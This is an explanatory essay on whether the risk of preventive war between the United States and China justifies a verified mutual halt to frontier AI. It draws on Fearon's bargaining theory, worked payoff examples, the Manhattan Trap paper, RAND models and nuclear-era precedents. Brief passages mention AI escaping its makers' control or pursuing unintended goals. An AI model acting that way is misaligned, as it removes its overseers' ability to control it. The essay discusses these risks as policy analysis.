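# Avoiding great-power war as a reason for a mutual halt to frontier AI development

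## The argument and the theory of war behind it

The United States and China lead the world in frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI systems, and many American officials and company heads describe the two countries as rivals in a race. The best-known calls to stop that race come from people who fear that humans will lose control of what they build. A separate argument for stopping concerns war, and it applies even if advanced AI does exactly what its owners tell it to do. If one country nears a commanding lead in AI, the other may attack to prevent it, or the two may arm against each other until a crisis escalates into war. On this view, both would be safer if they stopped together and let each other verify that they had stopped.

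The argument depends largely on how capable AI becomes. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) would match or exceed people at most cognitive tasks. Artificial superintelligence (ASI) would be far more capable than people at nearly all of them. Some writers expect that the first state to build ASI would gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead so large that the state could impose its will on all others and keep doing so.

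### The six premises

The argument runs as follows:

1. A lead in frontier AI could give one state a decisive strategic advantage, or at least its rival's leaders think so.
2. The rival notices while it still has time to act.
3. The rival's leaders would rather risk a war than let the other state overtake them.
4. An attack looks workable to them, or else the fear alone breeds crises and arming that could end in war.
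5. Each side can verify that the other has halted.
6. A halt lowers the risk of war more than the alternatives do.

The likelihood of a decisive advantage is disputed. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) cites Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, who thinks a lead of only months could be decisive because months might separate roughly human-level AI from substantially superhuman AI. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, puts the chance that a country would gain such an advantage if it alone developed ASI at more than one half, but does not derive the figure. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, are much less sure. To dominate a nuclear power, a state would have to reduce the harm it expects from retaliation to a level it could tolerate, and they note that this would require many demanding technical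 conditions to hold.

The argument could hold even if their doubt is justified, because a mistaken fear can also start a war. Patell and Guest think the risk of extreme preventive action may rise if other governments perceive American AI as a severe enough threat, whether or not the feat is possible. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) make a similar point about crises, where even an unjustified fear of a first strike could make a government quick to attack. But the argument still requires governments to believe in the threat, and Rendall and colleagues expect policymakers to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction for lack of concrete evidence. They think this complacency may reduce the risk of preventive war.

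Someone could agree that a race invites war and still reject a halt, either because inspectors would miss cheating or because a less demanding measure would keep the peace equally well. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) compares a halt with three other courses. It was written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that favours a halt. The paper rates the risk of war as low under a coordinated halt, medium under light regulation of private companies, and high under either an American government project to win the race or a standoff in which states hold each other back by threatening sabotage. These ratings are the two researchers' own judgements, not based on a model or data, so they show what someone who accepts the sixth premise believes but give little independent reason to accept it.

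### A halt, a slowdown and limits on use

A mutual halt is an agreement by rival states to stop developing more capable frontier AI, with checks on both sides. Existing systems could stay in service. Barnett and Scher use "halt" more broadly, for a worldwide moratorium on both developing and deploying frontier systems, perhaps for decades, until researchers have good reason to think development can resume safely. They distinguish this from an "Off Switch", the technical, legal and institutional means to halt on demand. A government could help build an Off Switch while continuing to develop AI.

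Under a slowdown, capability keeps rising, but more slowly. One side may stay ahead and may even eventually dominate, but the change takes longer, which matters a great deal in the theory below. Limits on use, such as a rule that only humans may order a nuclear launch, do not restrict capability. Such a rule could make a crisis less dangerous, but it offers little to a government that fears its rival's future strength, because a state strong enough to dominate would also be strong enough to drop the rule.

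A halt by only one country would not reduce this risk of war. The other country would take the lead, and the country that had halted would then fear its rival.

### Why a coming shift in power can start a war

A security dilemma arises when what one state does to protect itself makes another feel less safe and respond in kind. AI can easily create one. Rendall and colleagues observe that AI capability, unlike planes or missiles, cannot be counted, and that tests of it are imprecise, so governments are likely to reach different conclusions about the balance of power. Each may then build more as a precaution.

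That explains arming better than it explains fighting. War destroys things both sides want, so two governments that could foresee how a war would end should be able to divide the disputed goods the same way and avoid the damage. The political scientist James Fearon, in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), asked why rational leaders sometimes fail to strike that bargain and gave two main answers.

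One cause of war is private information. Each side knows its own strength and resolve better than its opponent does, and each has a motive to bluff. The LessWrong post applies this to AI, where satellite images show roughly how large a data centre is but outsiders can hardly tell what algorithms it runs. More openness might therefore help the two sides agree on who is stronger, although the post concedes that a government could also become more alarmed if it learned more about its rival's progress.

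Fearon's other answer, the commitment problem, matters more here. A state that is about to become stronger cannot credibly promise not to exploit its strength. *Commitment Problems and Preventive War*, on the research blog Political Violence at a Glance, explains that the rising state would like to guarantee good behaviour and the declining state would like to accept the guarantee, but both know it would be worthless once the rising state dominates. Because no court or police force can enforce the guarantee, the declining state may fight now, while it still can.

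Fearon argues that the declining state attacks to avoid the peace it would have to accept later. Unlike the security dilemma as people usually describe it, this can happen even when the two governments understand each other's motives perfectly and the declining state does not fear invasion. His example is 1914, when German leaders watched Russian power grow and feared what a stronger Russia would do in the Balkans. Russia might have promised restraint there, but nobody could have held it to the promise. Fearon thinks this made Berlin much more willing to risk war, though he does not claim that it alone caused the First World War.

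An attack of this kind is preventive, meaning that a state uses force now to stop a rival from becoming stronger later. A pre-emptive attack responds to an assault thought to be imminent. Writers on AI often don't distinguish the two. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024), for example, describes a "preemptive" strike on American data centres before anyone has built ASI, which would be preventive by the usual definitions. The distinction matters because the dangers arise at different times. A preventive motive can build over years as one side pulls ahead, whereas a pre-emptive motive arises in a crisis, when each side thinks the other may be about to strike and that striking first would give it an advantage.

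Fearon also gives a condition for the pre-emptive case. If striking first rather than second raises a state's odds of winning by more than the two sides' combined costs of fighting, measured as shares of the prize, no peaceful division can hold, because one side or the other will always gain by attacking. He doubts that history offers a pure example. He thinks a first-strike advantage more often narrows the room for agreement and makes other causes of war more dangerous.

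Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, found that both kinds of attack share a mechanism, a sudden shift in power. A government that waits in a crisis causes such a shift by giving its opponent the chance to strike first. In general, bargaining breaks down when the shift within one period is larger than the bargaining surplus, which is what remains of the prize after each side has received as much as it could get by fighting. The condition therefore depends on both the size and the speed of the shift.

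### A worked example

Suppose two states dispute a prize worth 1 a year. Each values next year's prize at 0.9 of this year's, so the whole stream is worth 1 ÷ (1 − 0.9) = 10 today, and the part that begins next year is worth 9. One state is declining because the other will have far better AI from next year. The declining state would win a war now with probability 0.5, but from next year that probability falls to 0.05. Whoever wins a war keeps the prize forever. If there is no war, the declining state's share of the prize from next year equals its probability of winning a war then, which is 0.05.

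Fighting now is worth 0.5 × 10 to the declining state, less its cost of war, C. That makes 5 − C. If it waits, the most the rising state can give it this year is the entire prize, 1. After that it gets a twentieth of the remaining 9:

1 + 9 × 0.05 = 1.45

War pays if 5 − C is more than 1.45, so it pays whenever C is below 3.55.

Splitting the prize evenly for ever would be a better deal. The declining state would have 5, and neither state would suffer the damage of a war. But the rising state could break the deal next year, and the declining state's only recourse would then be a war with a one in twenty chance of success.

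Fearon's own model is harsher on the declining state, because the stronger state later pushes that state's share down to its odds of winning minus the cost of fighting. With these numbers, the declining state would be left with nothing once C passed 0.5, so waiting would be worth only 1, and war would be the better choice at any cost below 4.

The example is simplified. It assumes two states, each acting as a single decision-maker and neither averse to risk as such, that both know the odds and the costs. The shift happens once, on a known date, and never reverses. The assumption that fits AI least is probably that a war settles everything. A raid on data centres might only delay the other side's project, which is worth much less than winning the whole prize, although a raid might also cost less than a war.

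If the shift is uncertain, the declining state's odds fall to 0.05 with probability q and otherwise stay at 0.5. Waiting is then worth 5.5 − 4.05q, so war is better than waiting only if C is below 4.05q − 0.5. This limit is 3.55 at q = 1, as before, and about 1.5 at q = 0.5. When q is below roughly 12%, waiting is better even if C is zero.

Patell and Guest list three things a real adversary might doubt: whether AI can yield a decisive advantage, whether the United States is on course to get one, and whether it would use the advantage to crush other countries. A leader who gave each of these an even chance, assuming the earlier ones were true, would put q at 0.125. War would then be worthwhile only if the losses from it were less than 0.01, a thousandth of the whole prize. Moderate scepticism on several points therefore does much to keep the peace in this model, where the question comes up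 only once. A government that faced the same gamble every year would have more reason to worry.

Nuclear weapons make war more destructive, which weighs against fighting. The limit of 3.55 is about a third of everything at stake, and the losses from a nuclear war would surely exceed that. Powell's version, in which war destroys a fraction of the prize itself, supports the same conclusion. For patient states, a war that destroyed a fifth of the prize would be rational only if the odds of winning shifted by more than 25 percentage points. If war would destroy half the prize, no shift would be large enough to make it rational.

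Still, an attacker might not be sure that a strike would lead to nuclear war. Katzke and Futerman suggest that a rival might judge a limited strike, by cyberattack or conventional weapons, to be containable. Suppose the attacker would lose 50, five times the whole prize, in a nuclear war and nothing in a contained strike. If the shift in power is certain, striking is worthwhile when the chance of escalation is below about 7%. If q is 0.5, the threshold is about 3%. Nuclear weapons therefore make a preventive attack much harder to justify but don't rule it out, and leaders who valued their state's survival at more than 10 would accept proportionally higher risks. Whether any nuclear power would take that risk is a question for the historical evidence.

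A halt lowers q. Fearon notes that a rising state can have an incentive to limit the sources of its own new strength, since doing so may save it from attack. If both states halt and the odds stay at 0.5, each keeps half the prize and avoids the losses of a war. A halt is also a promise that a state might break, but the other side can still have the means to respond when that happens. By the time a state breaks a promise not to exploit overwhelming power, it is too late to respond. A halt keeps this advantage only as long as the checks on it work. If they would miss a secret project half the time, and leaders expect one, the rival has much the same fear as before.

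### Fast change and obedient machines

If the same fall in the odds, from 0.5 to 0.05, is spread evenly over nine years, the final balance of power is the same but the declining state no longer has a reason to fight. In the first year the rising state can offer it 0.95 of the prize. The declining state's position next year, with odds of 0.45, is worth 9 × 0.45 = 4.05 in today's terms, so the two together come to 5, as much as it would get even from a war that destroyed nothing. An offer of 0.90 is enough the next year, and the offers continue to fall after that. These offers are believable because the declining state could still fight the following year on nearly the same terms.

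So the argument needs a shift that is both large and fast. Katzke and Futerman argue that if ASI improved military capability gradually, other states could run their own projects and keep rough parity. An "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems speed up the research that produces better AI systems, would make the shift fast enough. Rendall and colleagues take this possibility seriously but also report the sceptical reply that even brilliant ideas have to go through procurement and production before they change anything. If the sceptics are right, the preventive motive for war is weak. A race could still produce tension and ill-judged crises, but the case for a full halt rather than a slowdown would lose much of its force.

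The declining state's calculation does not involve loss of control over AI. The state fears what a human government will do with powerful AI, and that fear is better founded the more reliably the AI obeys. By contrast, *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) bases its case for a moratorium on loss of control. It models two states that each choose between racing to ASI and pausing, and it assumes that racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe. Pausing serves a state's own interest once it judges the harm from ASI escaping control to be great enough. The other variables are the gap between the two states, the winner's advantage and uncertainty about the technology; war is not a separate variable. If states judged that harm to be close to nothing, the model would no longer support a moratorium, but the danger of preventive war would be unchanged.

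The two arguments also differ over when a halt could end. Barnett and Scher would let development resume once scientists knew how to do it without catastrophe. That discovery would not reassure a government afraid of its rival, and it might make things worse, since it would let whoever moved first build a dependable weapon. A halt meant to prevent war could safely end only when neither government expected the other's progress to leave it helpless, either because progress had become gradual or because the two had found a promise they could both believe.

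## The Manhattan Trap: why the reasons to race are reasons to stop

In November 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, published an annual report with 32 recommendations. MeriTalk reported that the top one was for Congress to fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI. The original Manhattan Project was the secret American effort that produced the atomic bomb during the Second World War. Axios (2025), which interviewed two of the commissioners the following February, described a broad appetite in both parties for outcompeting China.

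Aschenbrenner had made a fuller case for winning the race in June 2024. He feared that superintelligence could make totalitarian rule permanent. He also thought that if the United States had a comfortable lead, it could use part of it for extra safety work and then set up an international safety regime from a position of strength. Rendall and colleagues object that, for this plan to work, China would have to let the United States reach superintelligence without starting a preventive war. The United States would then have to intimidate China into accepting its terms, or else disarm and overthrow the Chinese government with tolerable losses.

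Katzke and Futerman begin *The Manhattan Trap* with the danger of a preventive war. They take two assumptions from the people who want to race, that ASI would be decisive and that governments are rational. They don't try to prove either one, but ask what else would follow if both were true.

### From the assumptions to a war

The case for racing depends on ASI giving its first owner a decisive military advantage. According to Katzke and Futerman, that advantage requires a sudden leap in capability that also undermines a nuclear power's ability to retaliate. The case also depends on governments acting rationally, caring above all about their own survival and understanding what ASI could do. A government that didn't understand ASI's potential would have no motive to race.

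But if these assumptions hold for the United States, they hold for China too. A Chinese government that saw an American ASI project pulling ahead would expect to lose its nuclear deterrent, its main protection against coercion. It could try to keep up by stealing the research. If the theft succeeded, the American lead would shrink and the race would have achieved little. If American security prevented the theft, China would lose a peaceful way of keeping up and have more reason to use force. Katzke and Futerman add that very tight security would probably concentrate the project in a few places, making it easier to destroy in a single attack.

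They see only three conditions under which the United States could race without a serious risk of war, and they reject each of them:

- China might not have grasped what ASI means. But then China would not be racing, and the United States would have no rival to beat.
- The United States might hide its progress. But outsiders can watch construction, energy use, supply chains and the movements of researchers, and even the Manhattan Project leaked to the Soviet Union.
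- China might think it could win. But that requires a very close race, in which neither side could spare the time for safety that Aschenbrenner hoped a lead would buy.

The reply to the first condition is weaker than it looks. Katzke and Futerman show that China's unawareness would remove the usual reason for hurrying, but it would also make hurrying safer. A government might want to finish ASI before its rival notices, because the rival would race or attack once it did.

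A faster final leap would also leave a rival less time to respond, so a preventive attack would have to target the project well before the leap. A publicly announced national programme would give early warning, but commercial data centres that serve millions of customers might not, even if their owners hoped to build ASI in them. The argument therefore works better against the Commission's proposal than against a race between private companies that their governments quietly support.

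Katzke and Futerman cite a war game as evidence that states would fight. In this simulated race to advanced AI, the states that had fallen behind regularly ended up in direct military conflict. The game is only weak evidence, because its players don't suffer the consequences of war. The paper's assumptions give a lagging state a motive to attack, but a nuclear power's decision would also depend on whether a strike would work and how the target would respond.

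The paper describes two further dangers that a state would face even if it avoided war. One is loss of control. An ASI strong enough to defeat the armies of great powers would threaten its own makers if it escaped their control, and a sudden leap in capability would leave them little time to learn how to control it. The other is concentration of power. Whoever controlled such a system could also overpower their own country's courts, legislature and army, so an American victory might end the democracy it was supposed to protect.

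### The game in numbers

Someone could accept all of this and still think a race unavoidable. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing whatever the other does, even though both would be better off if neither raced. Katzke and Futerman think the dangers make ASI a trust dilemma instead. Each side then likes mutual restraint best, and it races only if it doubts the other. The two games can differ by a single swap:

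| Outcome for one state | Trust dilemma | Prisoner's dilemma |
|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 4 | 3 |
| It races alone | 3 | 4 |
| Both race | 2 | 2 |
| It holds back alone | 1 | 1 |

Let p be the probability that the other state holds back. In the trust dilemma, holding back has an expected value of 4p + 1(1 − p) = 1 + 3p, and racing has an expected value of 3p + 2(1 − p) = 2 + p, so holding back is better when p is above one half. In the prisoner's dilemma, the expected values are 1 + 2p for holding back and 2 + 2p for racing, so racing is better by 1 however much the states trust each other.

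Katzke and Futerman's payoffs make restraint look more attractive. Their table gives a state 10 for mutual restraint, 2 for racing alone, 1 if both race and 0 for holding back alone, assuming the entries are ordered to match their description of the game. With these payoffs, a state should hold back if it thinks the other is more than about 11% likely to do so. Katzke and Futerman chose the numbers to illustrate the game, and the paper does not measure how much either government would lose.

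Without the other two dangers, the danger of war makes racing worse than mutual restraint only if war is likely enough and bad enough to outweigh the gain from dominance. Suppose one state races while the other holds back, and the result is either dominance or war. If the two are equally likely, racing is the worse choice whenever the loss from war is larger than the gain from dominance, both measured against mutual restraint. If the chance of war is only 5%, the loss has to be more than 19 times the gain. A nuclear war might well be that bad, but a contained exchange of cyberattacks would not be. In that case the two states would be in a prisoner's dilemma, unless the other dangers were enough to make racing worse than restraint.

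The outcome in which both race is also dangerous. Katzke and Futerman note that an arms race can cause a war when one side can no longer keep pace and tries to disrupt the other's programme. Rendall and colleagues describe how war could start even between equals. If one side has secretly broken into the other's computer networks, the victim may enter a confrontation without knowing that its forces are compromised, and both governments may fight because both expect to win.

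### How verification raises trust

In the trust dilemma, mutual restraint and mutual racing are both stable outcomes. Katzke and Futerman suggest that two governments that knew each other to be rational would need little verification, since neither would have a reason to defect. But a rational government races if it expects the other to race, so neither can predict what the other will do just from knowing that it is rational.

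Inspections can build enough trust to make holding back the better choice. Suppose a government thinks there is a 40% chance that the other side is holding back. With the trust-dilemma payoffs in the table, it should race. Inspectors then search for a secret project. They have a 50% chance of finding one if it exists, and they never raise a false alarm. Before the search, there was a 40% chance that the other side was holding back and a 30% chance that it was cheating and the inspectors would miss it. If they find nothing, the probability of restraint therefore rises to 40/70, or about 57%, and the government should hold back. A government that began at 10% would get only to about 18%, so mediocre inspections help mainly where some trust already exists. *Why Racing to Artificial Superintelligence Would Undermine America's National Security* (Katzke and Futerman 2025, in the magazine AI Frontiers)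 makes the general point that the worse a race would be, the less reliable the checks between the two states need to be.

Inspections can also discourage cheating, even in a prisoner's dilemma. A state that races alone gets 4 only if the other state fails to notice. If the other state notices and joins the race in time, each gets 2. A state that cheats with a chance d of discovery can therefore expect 4 − 2d, which is less than the 3 from mutual restraint if d is more than one half. So an agreement might survive even if Katzke and Futerman are wrong about which game the states are playing, as long as cheating is discovered early enough for the other side to catch up.

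States often reject arms control because inspectors who can see enough to confirm compliance may also see military secrets. Katzke and Futerman take this trade-off from the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, and concede that it probably rules out arms control for AI in general. They expect a treaty on ASI alone to do better, because an ASI project would look different from civilian work and no economy yet depends on ASI. That is plausible if ASI comes from a separate crash programme, but if it comes from steady improvements to commercial systems, inspectors would have no obvious way to tell banned work from civilian work.

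### Leaders and citizens may want different things

The payoffs treat each country as one person, but a president or party leader could rank the outcomes differently from the public. The clearest example is the concentration of power. Katzke and Futerman count it as a drawback of winning, which it is for citizens who would lose their democracy, but the few people who controlled the ASI might want it. A leader who did could prefer racing alone to mutual restraint, which would turn the game back into a prisoner's dilemma even if most people in both countries wanted to stop. Companies that profit from faster development could also push a government to race.

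This objection applies less to the danger of war, since a nuclear war would threaten the leaders' own lives and hold on power. It still applies to some extent, because leaders may suffer less from a limited war than their citizens do, and they may be overconfident that it would stay limited.

### RAND's two models

Katzke and Futerman rely on arguments about the dangers to decide which game the two states are in. Researchers at RAND, an American policy research organisation, have built models in which the game depends on the size of the risks and rewards.

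In the earlier model, from *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), two countries each choose between a baseline pace of development and an accelerated one that neglects safety. The country that builds AGI first receives A, and the other receives a smaller amount, B. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the slower country's chance falls to x. If at least one accelerates, both lose an amount c, which covers misuse, uncontrolled AI and instability between great powers.

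Accelerating against a slower rival raises a country's expected reward by (0.5 − x)(A − B). If that gain exceeds c, the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma. If it is smaller, they are in a coordination game with the same structure as the trust dilemma.

If A = 10, B = 2 and x = 0.25, the gain from accelerating is 0.25 × 8 = 2, and each country expects 6 when both keep to the baseline. A country that accelerates alone expects 7 if c is 1, so it is tempted to accelerate. If c is 3, it expects only 5 and prefers the baseline. Even then, a country that believes its rival will accelerate should accelerate too, because it will bear c either way and accelerating improves its odds. It should keep to the baseline only if it thinks the chance that its rival will do the same is above 2/3, which is the gain divided by c. A larger shared risk lowers this threshold, so cooperation requires less trust.

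This agrees with Katzke and Futerman about the structure of the problem but gives less support to a halt. In the baseline, AGI still arrives and one country still builds it first. If A stands for dominance over the other country, two careful competitors each face an even chance of being dominated, and the commitment problem is as bad as before. The model also applies c only when AGI arrives, so it cannot represent a war started to prevent AGI.

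Abraham and colleagues also model countries that choose repeatedly, until AGI appears, whether to accelerate or hold back. Each country benefits from partial progress and can punish a rival that accelerates by accelerating too. If AGI is probably many rounds away, cooperation can last, provided joint restraint benefits the countries more in each round than joint acceleration would. If AGI could arrive in the next round, a country that cheats may win before a rival can punish it. So when the gain from accelerating exceeds the shared risk, an agreement is easiest to keep while AGI seems distant, but leaders may also see the least need for one then.

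The later model is less encouraging about war in particular. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, starts with a single round between the United States and China. Cooperation would produce the most economic growth, but the two countries sabotage each other. Root then adds "wonder weapons" from AGI breakthroughs, repeated play and the possibility of pre-emptive strikes, each of which makes the competition fiercer and less stable. Cooperation can become possible when Root also adds risks that build up over time and threaten both countries, such as misuse, the spread of dangerous systems, or AI that pursues goals its makers did not intend.

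The possibility of attack is a reason for restraint in Katzke and Futerman's game, but it makes matters worse in Root's. The difference may come from how each models war. Katzke and Futerman include it in the payoff for racing, as a harm that racing causes. If striking is instead a move that a state can choose, a state that expects to gain from striking first has less reason to negotiate. A shared fear of war therefore helps only if neither government expects to gain from war.

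### Would it be safer to go faster?

The political scientist Sarah Kreps reaches nearly the opposite conclusion, arguing that faster development of AGI could improve strategic stability. She makes this argument in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a collection commissioned by RAND and Perry World House, a centre at the University of Pennsylvania. According to Perry World House, the contributors disagree about whether the greatest risks come from the ambiguous period before AGI or from the rapid, competitive race to build it.

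Getting through the period of ambiguity quickly could help if ambiguity is the main danger, but it would worsen Fearon's commitment problem by making the shift in power more abrupt. That problem does not depend on misjudgement.

### Is anyone racing yet?

In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) extend the argument beyond superintelligence and rely less on war. In their reconstruction, the case for racing assumes that AGI is feasible soon, that it would give its owner a decisive strategic advantage, that a nation's security depends on who gets that advantage, and that some other country is racing or soon will be. They grant all four assumptions at first and argue that racing would still be too dangerous. Preventive war is one of five catastrophic risks they list. The risks rest on different assumptions, so a reader who thinks nuclear powers would never attack over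 AI can still accept the others.

*The Manhattan Trap* then questions whether AGI would be decisive and whether anyone else is racing. It accepts that racing may be justified against an opponent who is certain to race, but argues that such certainty is implausible and that a country's own behaviour affects what its opponent does. In the trust dilemma above, a government that is 60% confident of its rival's restraint should hold back. If it races anyway as a precaution, the rival's confidence in it may fall below 50%, and the rival will then race for good reason.

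Rendall and colleagues, who include both of these researchers, returned to this question in October 2026. They doubt that China is racing to superintelligence. They don't see the secrecy or technology controls of the nuclear arms race, and they find that China, at least in public, doesn't talk or act as if it were trying to build superintelligence first. They also doubt that the United States has raced consistently, since it has repeatedly loosened its controls on chip exports and allowed sales to China of the H200, a powerful Nvidia AI chip, under certain conditions. In April 2025, Katzke and Futerman had thought the United States was moving towards a race. They pointed to its export controls and to Stargate, a private infrastructure venture whose investors promised at least $100 billion, compared with the Manhattan Project's cost of about $30 billion in today's money.

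Public behaviour can't rule out a secret programme or settle what Chinese leaders believe. But if Rendall and colleagues are right, the motive for preventive war is weaker today than the trap implies. A halt would also be easier to agree on, because neither government would have to abandon a race it thought it was winning.

The two papers therefore propose different remedies. Katzke and Futerman want the two governments to open a dialogue on ASI and work out how to verify restraint, perhaps leading to an agency like the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear facilities. Rendall and colleagues are more doubtful about a moratorium, because they question whether states would accept the monitoring and expect better algorithms to eventually let people build ASI on widely available hardware. They have more hope for joint research on safety, and for sharing safety methods even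 without an agreement. During the Cold War, the United States gave the Soviet Union information about permissive action links, devices that hinder the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons, because an accidental Soviet launch would have been a disaster for Americans too.

Sharing of this kind could reduce the risk that either country loses control of its AI, and Rendall and colleagues hope it would also signal that neither wants a race. It offers less protection against preventive war, because that danger remains even if AI stays under control.

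## Would a nuclear power attack over AI? RAND's study and the nuclear record

Fearon's theory and the Manhattan Trap both explain why a government might want to attack a rival's AI programme. In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a RAND working paper, Burdette and Demelash consider whether one would actually do it. They examine what rapid progress towards AGI would mean for international stability, leaving aside whether AGI will arrive. They conclude that war over AGI is unlikely in absolute terms, and that a state would be more likely to attack to keep a monopoly on AGI than to stop a rival from getting one.

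RAND's later version, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, keeps both conclusions but compares the odds of preventive "attacks" instead of preventive "war", the working paper's term. An attack could be a single raid, or a cyber operation that the victim chooses not to answer, so someone who accepts that war is unlikely could still expect some use of force.

### What raises the pressure to attack

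The later version has four main variables, which Clark (2025), in *Import AI 430*, quotes in a newsletter on AI research:

1. what kind of shift in power leaders expect;
2. how well the various ways of preventing it would work;
3. what each of them would cost;
4. whether leaders think conflict with the rival is coming anyway, either as a war or as excessive demands once the rival is stronger.

As in Fearon's model, the expected shift matters because a slow change gives a lagging state little reason to fight. *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), a report from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, adds that AGI would not automatically give its owner dominance. The owner would have to use it to do specific tasks more cheaply than by other means, and that might sometimes fail.

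An attack also has to set the rival back far enough to be worth it. Bombs can destroy chips, buildings and power lines, but not an idea that hundreds of researchers already know, and they may miss copies of a trained model. So an attack would delay the rival most if computing power is what limits its progress. The later RAND version recommends spreading out and hardening data centres so that AGI development doesn't depend on a few vulnerable sites.

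The risk of an attack over AI depends partly on whether a country expects conflict with its rival. Britain would fall behind an American AGI just as China would, but nobody expects Britain to bomb data centres in Virginia, because it doesn't expect the United States to attack or coerce it. Anything that makes Washington and Beijing less sure that they will fight therefore lowers the risk, even if AI advances just as fast.

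According to the later version, leaders might gamble on war if they believed that AGI would shift the balance of power decisively and permanently, that the shift would leave them at the mercy of enemies bent on their destruction, and that force could prevent this without a general war that destroyed them anyway. A government would be unlikely to believe all three, so the low estimate is plausible. It is still not very comforting, because the war could be nuclear.

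### Why the leader might be the attacker

Both versions examine three scenarios in which the pressure leads to force. For a halt, the most important comparison is between a state trying to stop its rival from reaching AGI first and a state that already has AGI and wants to remain the only one. Katzke and Futerman worry mainly that a lagging China would bomb an American project. Burdette and Demelash consider it more likely that the country with AGI would bomb the one without it.

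This fits the theory that declining states start preventive wars, because a state with the only AGI, though ahead, is about to decline relative to its rival. Its advantage shrinks as soon as the rival catches up, so it faces the same commitment problem as Germany before 1914.

The leading state would also find an attack easier to justify and carry out. It would know from experience what AGI can do, while a lagging state would be risking war over a forecast. AGI might help the leading state break into its rival's networks or weaken the rival's retaliation. A lagging state lacks this help, and it can try to steal the technology before it attacks.

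Some American analysts nevertheless want their government to prepare for an attack meant to keep a rival from getting AGI first. CNAS recommends a scenario exercise on when and how the United States might intervene to stop China from developing AGI. Jacob Stokes, who works on Asian security at the think tank, said at an event soon afterwards that American agencies should begin assessing what intelligence would justify extreme measures, up to military strikes on Chinese data centres. He said they should also weigh the risk of a general war. William Hartung of the Project on Government Oversight, a Washington non-profit, called it reckless to strike data centres because of what China might one day do with them. CNAS and Stokes are proposing to study the option, not to adopt it, but the discussion shows that the idea is no longer confined to theorists.

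If RAND is right about the monopoly, the timing of a halt matters a great deal, because neither state has a monopoly to defend if both stop before either has AGI. If they stop after one has it, the halt locks in that state's advantage, and the other must accept lasting inferiority or cheat. The finding also changes who has to be restrained, since the likelier attacker would be an American president if the United States won the race.

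### Does warning leaders make war more likely?

The later version puts the odds of an attack highest when leaders believe that AGI will bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, especially if they also expect rapid change and a lasting advantage for whoever develops it first. Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, points out that people who advise governments can either explain how powerful AGI may become, which could give leaders a reason to attack, or mostly keep quiet and hope that AGI turns out to be stabilising. This problem is worse for supporters of a halt, because no government will give up frontier AI unless it believes the technology is extraordinarily powerful.

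Clark thinks the future of conflict over AI probably depends mostly on whether leaders hold this belief. That seems too strong, because the belief mainly affects the shift in power that leaders expect. It doesn't make a strike more effective or retaliation less deadly, and a leader who is completely convinced about AGI might still be deterred by the other side's nuclear submarines.

Keeping quiet about the stakes is also risky, because leaders may still discover them late. Rendall and colleagues think states would be especially likely to risk nuclear war if a rival's leading AI systems were evidently going through an intelligence explosion. A government that first grasped the stakes at that point would have almost no time to negotiate.

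Suppose, using invented numbers, that leaders who learn late attack 20% of the time and leaders who never learn don't attack. Leaders who get an early warning negotiate, and the risk of an attack is then 1% if the talks produce a halt and 10% if they fail. If unwarned leaders have a one in five chance of learning late, saying nothing carries a risk of 0.2 × 20% = 4%, and a warning lowers the risk only if the talks succeed more than two-thirds of the time. If the chance of learning late is one half, saying nothing carries a risk of 10%, and a warning is better if the talks have any chance of success.

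So the case for silence depends on whether leaders would think about the subject anyway. They probably would, because a commission advising Congress has already recommended a national project to reach AGI, and the companies building it advertise their progress.

A leader whose advisers say only that AGI brings dominance has a reason to get it first. If they also warn that its makers may lose control of it, winning looks less attractive. But the leader still has a reason to attack a rival who keeps developing it, because that rival now looks dangerous even if it means no harm.

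Leaders may also remain unsure, whatever anyone tells them. RAND's *Riesgos geopolíticos en una carrera hacia la inteligencia artificial general*, a separate paper, draws on the history of power shifts and nuclear proliferation. It suggests that uncertainty about AGI might make the pressure to act especially strong, or might discourage leaders from taking great risks over a danger whose size and timing they can't judge.

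### What nuclear powers have done before

Nuclear programmes are the nearest comparison, because a rival's first bombs also threatened to change the balance of power. In the six cases below, a nuclear-armed state attacked such a programme or considered doing so. (Israel has never confirmed that it has nuclear weapons, but most experts believe it had them by 1981.)

| Target | Who considered an attack | Could the target retaliate with nuclear weapons? | Did an attack follow? |
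|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union, 1945–49 | United States | No | No |
| China, 1960–64 | United States | No | No |
| China, 1969 | Soviet Union | Yes, with a small force | No |
| Iraq, 1981 | Israel | No | Yes |
| Syria, 2007 | Israel | No | Yes |
| Iran, since 2025 | Israel and the United States | No | Yes |

The American atomic monopoly is the closest match to a monopoly on AGI. Some officers and public figures, fearing what Stalin would do with a bomb, argued for war before the Soviet Union could build one. The Truman administration never adopted the idea. Its stockpile was small at first, and a military review under General Hubert Harmon concluded in May 1949 that the planned atomic attack on 70 Soviet cities would not by itself force a surrender. The Soviet army could meanwhile have overrun much of western Europe. Washington also thought it had more time. The CIA considered mid-1953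 the most likely date for a Soviet bomb, but the first test came in August 1949. Even after that test, NSC-68, a strategy paper that officials gave Truman in spring 1950, rejected preventive war, partly on moral grounds and partly because an attack would probably not be decisive.

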